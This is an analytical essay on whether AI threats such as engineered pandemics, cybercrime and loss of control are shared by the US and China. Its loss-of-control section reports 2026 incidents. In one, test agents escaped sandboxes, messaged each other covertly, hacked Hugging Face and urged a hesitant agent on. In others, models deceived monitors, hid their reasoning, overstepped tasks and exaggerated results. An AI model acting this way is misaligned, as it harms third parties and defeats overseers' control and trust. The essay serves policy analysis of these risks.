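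In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

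That is evidence against the strongest fears about those models, but it is weaker than it sounds. Only about nine participants finished the core tasks, so the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. That range includes a slight hindrance, no effect and a large benefit.

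The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Within a few releases, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to hack the British institute's hardest network to succeeding in every completed run, so a null result can go out of date quickly. Laboratory work may change more slowly, because beginners can make mistakes with their hands even when the instructions are perfect. The trial did not test people with a few years of training, who might benefit more than beginners from better advice.

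Developers' assessments have become more cautious. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help beginners develop biological weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treats that model as having reached the company's lower danger threshold, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. A company may treat a model as having reached a threshold only because it can no longer show that the model is safe, so these decisions are weaker evidence of uplift than a trial would be.

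The case for treating this threat as shared rests on the damage, d, which would be enormous for both countries. There is little evidence about its probability, p. Even if p is small, the damage from a pandemic can justify considerable joint effort, provided that the effort would lower p.

### Are both countries attacked by the same people?

Supporters of the claim that states share an exposure to cyberattacks have not offered enough evidence for it. Zheng writes that Chinese and American perceptions of the threat overlap heavily, and there is some evidence of this. Martin notes that the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official has voiced concerns about AI and hacking similar to those of Western agencies. But none of the figures from Britain, Japan and the United States counts victims in China, and the FBI does not break down worldwide campaigns by country. It is therefore unclear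 from these figures whether Chinese banks and hospitals suffer as many attacks as American ones, or whether the same gangs attack them.

Most of the known victims are outside China. The reported victims of ARTEX include South Korean banks, American organisations and, in October, the European Commission. Some of the attackers appear to be Chinese, and the FBI says that state-sponsored groups use the tool alongside criminals. Attacks on Chinese companies would probably be missing from these reports, because Western security companies mostly report on their own customers. Still, criminals have a reason to avoid victims at home, where the police can reach them. If gangs in China mainly rob foreigners, Beijing loses less from their attacks than Washington does and has less reason of its own to stop them.

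The United States and China are probably more evenly exposed to terrorism. In Kabul, Islamic State Khorasan has claimed attacks on American troops at the airport in 2021 and on a hotel popular with Chinese visitors in 2022. A group like that would have no reason to spare either country if it released a pathogen, and could not control where the pathogen spread.

The two governments may also disagree about which groups are dangerous. Li Qiang, another contributor to the report by Lu and colleagues, defines non-state actors in the broadest sense, including companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as terrorists and hackers. Li names the use of AI to split the country as one danger. If Beijing drew up a list on that basis, it might include organisations that Washington considers legitimate campaigners and even funds. Both governments would be much more likely to list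 ransomware gangs and people trying to cause a pandemic.

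## AI systems that escape human control

An AI system that had escaped its operators' control and was pursuing its own goals would have no reason to spare any country, including the one that built it, whereas criminals and terrorists choose their victims. Some people therefore regard loss of control as the most fully shared AI threat. Neither the US nor the Chinese government could benefit from it, as a government might from a hacking gang that robs only foreigners.

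The argument has three steps:

1. Capable AI systems may acquire goals that their developers did not intend.
2. The developers may fail to notice those goals, or fail to correct them.
3. The resulting damage would cross borders.

Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than by writing a list of them. In reinforcement learning, a standard method, the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, even if that behaviour is cheating. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, more passwords and less risk of a shutdown, so systems with very different goals might all come to seek these things. A system that seeks them could do great harm without being hostile to people.

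### Unintended goals

In July 2026 AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, the platform that a Chinese model later helped to defend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident in detail. The company was testing how well several models could hack when their safeguards were reduced, using machines that it had tried to cut off from the internet. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its agents found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and they searched other companies' computers for the answers to their tests. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

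OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to training that had rewarded cheating. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their test environment, and the training reinforced this habit. The agents also rarely gave up on a task, even an apparently impossible one. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198.

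Whether this counts as an unintended goal is disputed. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who denied that the agent had gone rogue. In his view, it did what it was asked to do by cheating.

But the interview appeared in July, a month before OpenAI published its findings, some of which fit Woodward's description poorly. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access for the group. Many were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's marking scheme required more. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real systems, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

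The agents adopted goals from one another that no human had given them, which is a modest version of step 1. But they don't seem to have been following a plan. They interfered with each other, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that they had any lasting goals.

The cases at Anthropic are weaker evidence. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told that they had no internet access. They did have it because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal and mainly blames operational failure.

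The Claude models reacted differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped on its own. This is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to establish a trend. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company had found a fourth case by September.

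### Noticing and correcting them

OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, but the agents had found a new way to communicate by July 8. Two days later, the agents obtained passwords for Hugging Face. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until July 19, after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

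OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day the alarm sounded. The agents were not fully beyond control, because their operators could still switch them off. The journalist Seetharaman reported that OpenAI also paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, but it discovered them only in late July. Neither of the two victims it had managed to contact by then had noticed anything.

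In September, by contrast, OpenAI caught a problem before release and cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which concerned staying within its authority and reporting what it had done. So a developer can detect such behaviour and act on it, at some commercial cost. But OpenAI's newer model behaved worse than its predecessor, so the improvement seen in Anthropic's newer model may not be typical.

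Tests like these work only if models behave in them as they would elsewhere. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

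The sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot check their accounts, though employees see models that nobody else does. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident supports this, since the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had not released. A government that monitors only its rival's published models would miss this kind of danger.

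### Ordinary accidents and global catastrophes

Damage has already crossed borders on a small scale. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) recounts that on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a portal run by Services Australia. The portal held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), the agent did not reach individuals' medical records, but the government did not hear about the breach for almost three months. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable".

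An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website, the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Days later, it disclosed a break-in at another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). Collins's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had also taken over a German wiki forum and that the company kept quiet about it for weeks.

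Accidents of this kind could happen to any country with computers on the internet, and nobody has to believe in superhuman machines to see that the risk is shared. Premise 2, that a country cannot protect itself alone, is harder to support. The Claude models got in through weak passwords and other basic faults that the victims could have fixed themselves, although ordinary precautions would have helped much less against the agents at Hugging Face, which used previously unknown flaws. An accident between the United States and China could also be more dangerous than its direct damage would suggest. OpenAI took almost three months to tell a friendly government what had happened. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese ministry and nobody explained it for that long, Beijing might well take it for espionage.

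In an extinction-level scenario, a system would have to evade every attempt to shut it down, obtain the means to keep running, and gain enough power to overwhelm human resistance. If that happened, all countries would be almost equally exposed, since none could avoid the consequences. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to this. They make the first two steps of the argument more believable, but they provide little evidence about whether a system could defeat a government that was trying to stop it.

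Between these extremes, a runaway system could harm some countries more than others. It would need powerful computers, most of which are in the United States, and its first victim might be its own developer, as OpenAI was. It might also work with one government against another if that served its goals. The claim that it would have no reason to spare anyone is strongest for the largest disasters, for which there is the least evidence.

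### Chinese tests

All the incidents described here involved American companies. That doesn't show that Chinese agents behave better, because their developers may not have looked as hard for such incidents or may not have published what they found.

Chinese researchers have tested AI systems for some of the abilities they would need to escape human control. In early 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai examined whether 32 AI systems could make a working copy of themselves without human help. Eleven succeeded, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers had told the systems to do it, so the test showed whether they could copy themselves, not whether they would do so unprompted. It is also far easier for a system to copy itself on a machine set up for the purpose than onto a stranger's defended server.

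In November 2025, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the first report from its risk-monitoring platform. The report scored 50 models from 15 leading companies in China, the United States and Europe for risk in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In every area, the highest score had reached a new peak during the previous year. The scores combine a model's capabilities with the strength of its safeguards, so a rising peak may reflect greater ability rather than worse behaviour. They also predate the models that caused the trouble in 2026. The report matters to the argument mainly because a Chinese organisation applied the same tests to Chinese and American models and treated loss of control as a risk for all of them.

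### How likely is a catastrophe?

Some analysts think the catastrophe is too unlikely, or its probability too uncertain, to guide policy. Estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2023, and its results show how rough such estimates are. The median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other researchers in the survey answered a question only about that outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan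 and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the probability.

Many useful measures are worth taking whatever the estimate of the risk. Secure test environments and prompt warnings to foreign victims would be justified by accidents like the Australian one alone. This is a better reply to low estimates than the usual one, also made about engineered pandemics, that even a small chance of so large a loss matters. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, but that reasoning can justify almost any expense if the imagined disaster is big enough. The disagreement over probabilities is hard to avoid when the proposal is a costly agreement to halt development.

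### Who holds the controls, and who creates the risk

Another objection is that who controls a powerful AI system matters more than whether the system might disobey. Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins" presupposes that the winner's AI will obey. A perfectly obedient system could help one country dominate the other, and the losing side might fear that as much as a system nobody controls. Leaders have said that humans should keep control of AI without specifying which humans.

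Supporters of cooperation answer that neither government can benefit from a powerful AI system it can't control, so each has its own reasons to want the problem solved. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a method that makes a system reliably obedient also makes it a better weapon. The United States and China can therefore face the same danger and still be reluctant to share the methods for preventing it.

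Another objection is that states may be equally exposed to the risk but not equally responsible for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a global loss of control over ten years is 1%, of which American laboratories contribute 0.8 percentage points and Chinese ones 0.2. By eliminating its own contribution, China could reduce the risk only to 0.8%, while the United States could reduce it to 0.2% on its own. China would then depend on American caution far more than the United States would on Chinese caution, and Beijing could reasonably ask why it should share the burden equally.

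But those proportions would change. Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, and OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the Chinese share of the risk would grow. A fair agreement might therefore require more of American companies at first, but it would have to cover Chinese developers before they caught up.

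## Smaller states, rogue states and the attackers themselves

The broadest version of the argument is that AI threatens every state, including those that build no advanced models and those that would gladly misuse them. It may even apply to criminals and terrorists, who live in the same world as their victims. The scope of the argument matters in practice because a government that benefits from a danger has little reason to help reduce it.

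### States that build no frontier models

Most countries have no company that could train a frontier model, so their governments have almost no influence over which dangerous abilities appear or who can use them. They have some influence over how much damage an attack causes, which depends on things like backup systems, trained police and regulators who make banks install updates. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, argues that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled cybercrime, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure, and less able to respond. Qi adds that even a small group could cause disproportionate disruption in such a country, and that the effects could spread across its borders.

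An attack on Costa Rica in 2022 shows how bad the damage can be. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, crippled more than 20 government agencies, including the finance ministry, in an incident that lasted nearly two months. AI probably played little part, since the attack happened before ChatGPT existed. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank book, puts the cost at 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. The same share of American GDP would be more than $700 billion, far more than any cyberattack on the United States has cost.

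Figures on countries' defences support the same conclusion, but they are rough. *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, gives the World Bank's estimate that 77% of the emerging economies with the highest financial risks have weak cybersecurity, compared with 12% of high-income countries. This seems to compare the most fragile emerging economies with all rich countries, which would exaggerate the gap between typical poor and rich countries. The World Bank's *From Fiction to Reality* reports that between 2014 and 2023 cyber incidents grew 3.1-fold in countries with weak national cybersecurity and doubled in those with stronger protection. But countries with weak security may also have moved online faster in those years, which would have increased incidents regardless of their security.

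INTERPOL (2026) surveyed 36 African countries and found that AI enabled 55% of the cybercrime reported there. "Enabled" could cover anything from a better-written email to an automated break-in, so the figure does not show how much difference AI made. INTERPOL also called police readiness for AI "alarmingly low". According to allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), the same survey found that reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million, and that 72% of the countries had scam centres on their territory.

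These losses are small by American standards. In 2024, Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime, more than 80 times the African figure, and their losses were also larger relative to the size of their economy. Many African victims probably never report a crime, but Africans also have less money online to steal. So there is good evidence that poorer countries are less able to respond and can suffer worse disasters, but not that they lose more in an average year.

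Weak defences in poor countries are a problem for rich ones too, because scam centres can reach victims anywhere and large companies depend on suppliers all over the world. In a World Economic Forum survey, 65% of large companies named suppliers and other outside firms as the greatest barrier to their cyber resilience, up from 54% a year earlier, according to Engineering News' *Global threat of cyber-fraud necessitates sharing intelligence, aligning standards*.

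### Access to the best defensive models

AI can also help defenders, but the companies that make the best models, and at times the American government, decide who gets them. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in April 2026, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Gadgets 360 (2026) names seven of those countries, including Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India, the only developing country among the seven.

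Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. After the expansion, about 200 organisations had access, or at most one in a thousand of those who would need it. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These requirements are a sensible precaution against theft of the model's abilities, but the organisations with the weakest security need the most help and are the least likely to meet them.

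Governments also got unequal access. Britain's AI institute had trusted-partner status from the start, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had no access, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on a software company's blog. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

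Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, but ENISA lost access, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports. About two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls by July 1 and never explained them.

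The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and no known attack succeeded because of it. But one American order had cut off the cybersecurity agency of a bloc of mostly American allies, and a smaller country would have even less influence over such a decision. Access to the strongest models is still selective. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version as available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

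Countries without access still benefit from some of this work. When a partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, anyone who installs the update is protected, and Anthropic chose many of its partners for that reason. But nobody in the programme is likely to check a tax portal that a small country's finance ministry built. The ministry could check the portal with a Chinese open-weight model, which would be less capable but which it could use without a foreign government's permission. Rules that kept powerful open-weight models from criminals would also keep them from the ministry. Smaller states might therefore lose more than the United States or China from an agreement to restrict such models, unless the agreement gave them another way to defend themselves.

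### North Korea and the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking campaign that it attributes to North Korea, and North Korea denied responsibility. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US authorities had already linked TraderTraitor to earlier thefts meant to raise money for the North Korean government. If the FBI is right, a government profited from a multibillion-dollar cybercrime.

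Binance's initial report, summarised in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), describes an operation that took months. In June, an employee who worked on the exchange's digital wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance caught this and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they interviewed a second engineer for a job at a fictitious company and got the engineer to download malicious code. On October 20, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's own internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later they began to empty the wallets, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

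People disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterward that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) found no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thought its speed suggested that the hackers were using AI to improve their methods. Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argued in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the victim's AI was new. He said that none of the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reuse of stolen passwords, required an AI model.

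Segal's account fits the public evidence best. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the laundering was extremely fast, with about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets. It also reports that Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic thought ordinary automation with human oversight was more likely than an AI agent. Zhao also has a reason to blame AI, since the alternative is to blame Binance. But the hackers destroyed many of their tools and traces as they went, so they may have used AI in ways that investigators cannot see.

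The theft is therefore a weak example of AI-enabled crime, but it shows who would benefit if AI made such crimes easier. Binance said that about $2.85 billion had been frozen, which left roughly $3.4 billion. By South Korean estimates, North Korea's economy produces about $30 billion a year, so the remainder is worth more than a tenth of annual output, though the launderers will take a share. The damage from such a crime, d in the earlier notation, is negative for North Korea.

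That gain harms other countries twice. They lose the stolen money, and North Korea uses it to fund its weapons programmes, according to the former FBI official Cynthia Kaiser, whom Greig quotes. China has some influence over the profits. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese criminal syndicates for a lump sum or a percentage. If Chinese police made that trade riskier, the syndicates would probably give North Korea less for the funds.

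North Korea would not benefit from a pandemic. It closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out COVID-19, which sharply reduced its trade with China, but it still announced an outbreak in May 2022. State media later reported more than four million cases of fever. Closing the border may have delayed the disease by two years, but a more contagious or more lethal virus could do terrible harm in a country with poor hospitals.

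The threat a runaway AI system poses to North Korea depends on how powerful the system is. Very few North Korean computers are on the global internet, so an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not affect the country. A system powerful enough to overwhelm human resistance would harm it before long.

North Korea's interests therefore conflict. Its hackers benefit from capable models with weak safeguards, but the same models might help someone else make a pathogen. Its leaders might reasonably conclude that the money from hacking is certain and a pandemic is unlikely. The US government has long assessed that North Korea has a biological weapons programme, so the country's exposure to disease has evidently not deterred its leaders from pursuing such weapons.

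### Can an attack return to the attacker?

The blowback argument is the main reason to think that even attackers share the danger. Someone who releases a new virus in a foreign city may find it spreading at home a few weeks later, where it could infect their own family. This risk should discourage anyone who wants to survive.

Suppose an attacker values a successful attack at B and expects the attack to rebound with probability q, causing the attacker a loss of c. The attacker has a reason to hold back if q × c is greater than B. This condition can fail if the attacker does not mind the loss, underestimates q, or has a weapon whose q really is close to zero.

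Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the best-known case of attackers who were not put off. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a final war was coming and that his followers would survive it. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The group had tried biological weapons first. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but the strain was a harmless one made for animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Asahara also led a trip to Zaire in 1992, reportedly in part to look for the Ebola virus.

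Aum had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it failed with biological weapons mostly because it lacked the right skills and materials. The case still worries people because AI might supply some of the missing knowledge. But it is not clear evidence against the blowback argument, because sarin and anthrax do not spread from person to person and so could not have come back to the group as an epidemic. The case shows that an organised group can want death on a vast scale, but Aum's members expected to survive, so it does not show that such a group would knowingly include itself among the dead.

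Attackers who do want to survive can misjudge what they release. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which the United States and Britain attribute to North Korea, copied itself from machine to machine and infected many computers in China, North Korea's main ally. The same two governments say Russian military hackers released another worm, NotPetya, against Ukraine that year. It spread around the world and hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. A terrorist who relies on a vaccine could make the same kind of mistake, because a virus may mutate until the vaccine no longer works. O'Hanlon mentions a stranger possibility, raised by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in which a superintelligent AI manipulates a person who might not understand the risk at all into creating and releasing a lethal virus.

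Most attacks carry no such risk. A gang that empties a bank account or a terrorist who sends a drone at a chosen target can expect to avoid the direct effects. Of the seven kinds of misuse Chan lists, only biological weapons are likely to spread back to their user, and then only if they are contagious. The blowback argument therefore applies mainly to the deadliest weapons, and the risk of blowback gives criminals almost no reason to stop.

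The risk that a pandemic would also harm the attackers probably deters most governments, and most armed groups with territory or supporters to protect. But if 100 groups were able to start a pandemic, it would take only one to do so. If AI gives more people this ability, it also increases the chance that one of them will be indifferent to dying or badly mistaken about the danger.

### Which threats reach everyone?

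No state could count on escaping an engineered pandemic or a global loss of control, but a pandemic would still harm some states more than others. At the end of 2021, a year after vaccination against COVID-19 began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in rich countries had.

Cyberattacks, AI-assisted fraud and smaller accidents with AI agents are widespread, but how much they harm a country depends heavily on its own defences. Some groups also profit from theft and extortion, including criminal gangs, the launderers who serve them and at least one government. The United States and China could ask every state to help prevent a pandemic on the grounds that doing so is in its own interest. To reduce cybercrime, however, they would have to act against people who make a living from it, some of them in China.

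## Threats the United States and China pose to each other

Much of the danger that US and Chinese officials see in AI comes from each other's governments. This is the strongest argument against treating AI threats as shared. When Chinese state hackers use AI to break into an American network, for example, the Chinese government does not want to prevent the attack.

### Hacking and military AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its Claude model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude's output also exaggerated its results,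 which slowed the hackers down. Anthropic could see how they used its model, but outsiders cannot check its attribution because it did not publish the technical evidence. The Chinese government says it opposes all hacking and usually dismisses such accusations as unproven.

An older campaign worries American officials more, although it does not seem to have depended on AI. In February 2024, US agencies said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into computers at energy, water, transport and communications organisations. Water plants hold little information worth stealing, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to cause disruption in a future conflict. A Chinese government cybersecurity centre replied that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that the US government had invented its link to the Chinese government.

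China makes similar accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of a long hacking campaign against the centre that keeps China's official time, which banks and power grids rely on. The American embassy did not address the charge directly and called China the most active and persistent cyber threat. Outsiders can't check this accusation either. But documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden show that the agency had broken into Huawei's internal network, so Beijing has good reason to fear American hacking.

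Both countries' armed forces also want AI for a possible war against the other. The Washington Times (2026) lists offensive hacking and possible work on biological weapons among the Chinese uses of AI that concern American analysts. The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, and said the programme was meant to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Chinese planners therefore have some reason to regard the leading American laboratories as military suppliers.

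### American fears of Chinese models

Washington also accuses Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers to a very large number of questions. MeriTalk reports that in April 2026 the White House alleged distillation on an industrial scale. Two months earlier, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

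China replied that the United States was trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). This reply attacks American motives but does not address the evidence about the accounts. Distillation is an ordinary technique that American companies use on their own models, so the complaint is about deception and lack of permission. Distillation also matters for safety, because a copy can acquire a model's skills without its safeguards.

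The two House committee chairs who reported on Chinese open-weight models in November fear dependence on them as much as theft. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think AI models will be harder to trace, since a company can download one, rename it and build it into other products.

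American companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor) used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

The comparison with Huawei is imperfect. A phone network relies on the equipment manufacturer for repairs and updates, which gives the manufacturer access to the network. But a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending any data to the developer, and the developer cannot switch the model off. The chairs' better argument is that a model may have security weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Part of their evidence is in a classified annex, so the public case may be weaker than the full one.

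CNAS (2026) describes two ways Chinese AI could harm the United States. The Chinese state could use it directly, or Chinese systems could spread so widely that other countries come to depend on them. CNAS argues that this spread would give Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". It would also give criminals capable tools, and China has some reason to help with that part of the problem.

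Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a different conclusion on November 20. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. A lead gives defenders some time, but it doesn't stop criminals from using models they have already downloaded. American companies were well ahead when hackers used a Chinese model to break into the South Korean banks.

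### Chinese fears of American controls

Many in Beijing see American policy as an attempt to hold back China's technology and its rise as a power. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop them from getting around the existing restrictions.

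The rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's foreign ministry called this economic coercion. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

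At about the same time, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect sensitive AI technology. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and AI models. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. Singapore signed the declaration but is also on the new licence list, so membership does not put a country above suspicion.

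Other American documents make the Chinese reading easy to believe. In August, the State Department drafted a letter telling 35 countries to "choose deliberately" on AI. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reports that countries joining China's rival framework would probably lose their place in the American-led coalition. In April, the House Select Committee on China wrote that the United States and its allies still controlled the "key chokepoints" that would determine whether China could achieve durable leadership in AI, and complained that Washington was not fully using them.

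Some Chinese commentators extend this suspicion to AI safety itself. Before the September talks, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that they could become another attempt to contain China (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Amodei's essay that month called for both a slowdown on safety grounds and keeping the chip controls to slow China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reports.

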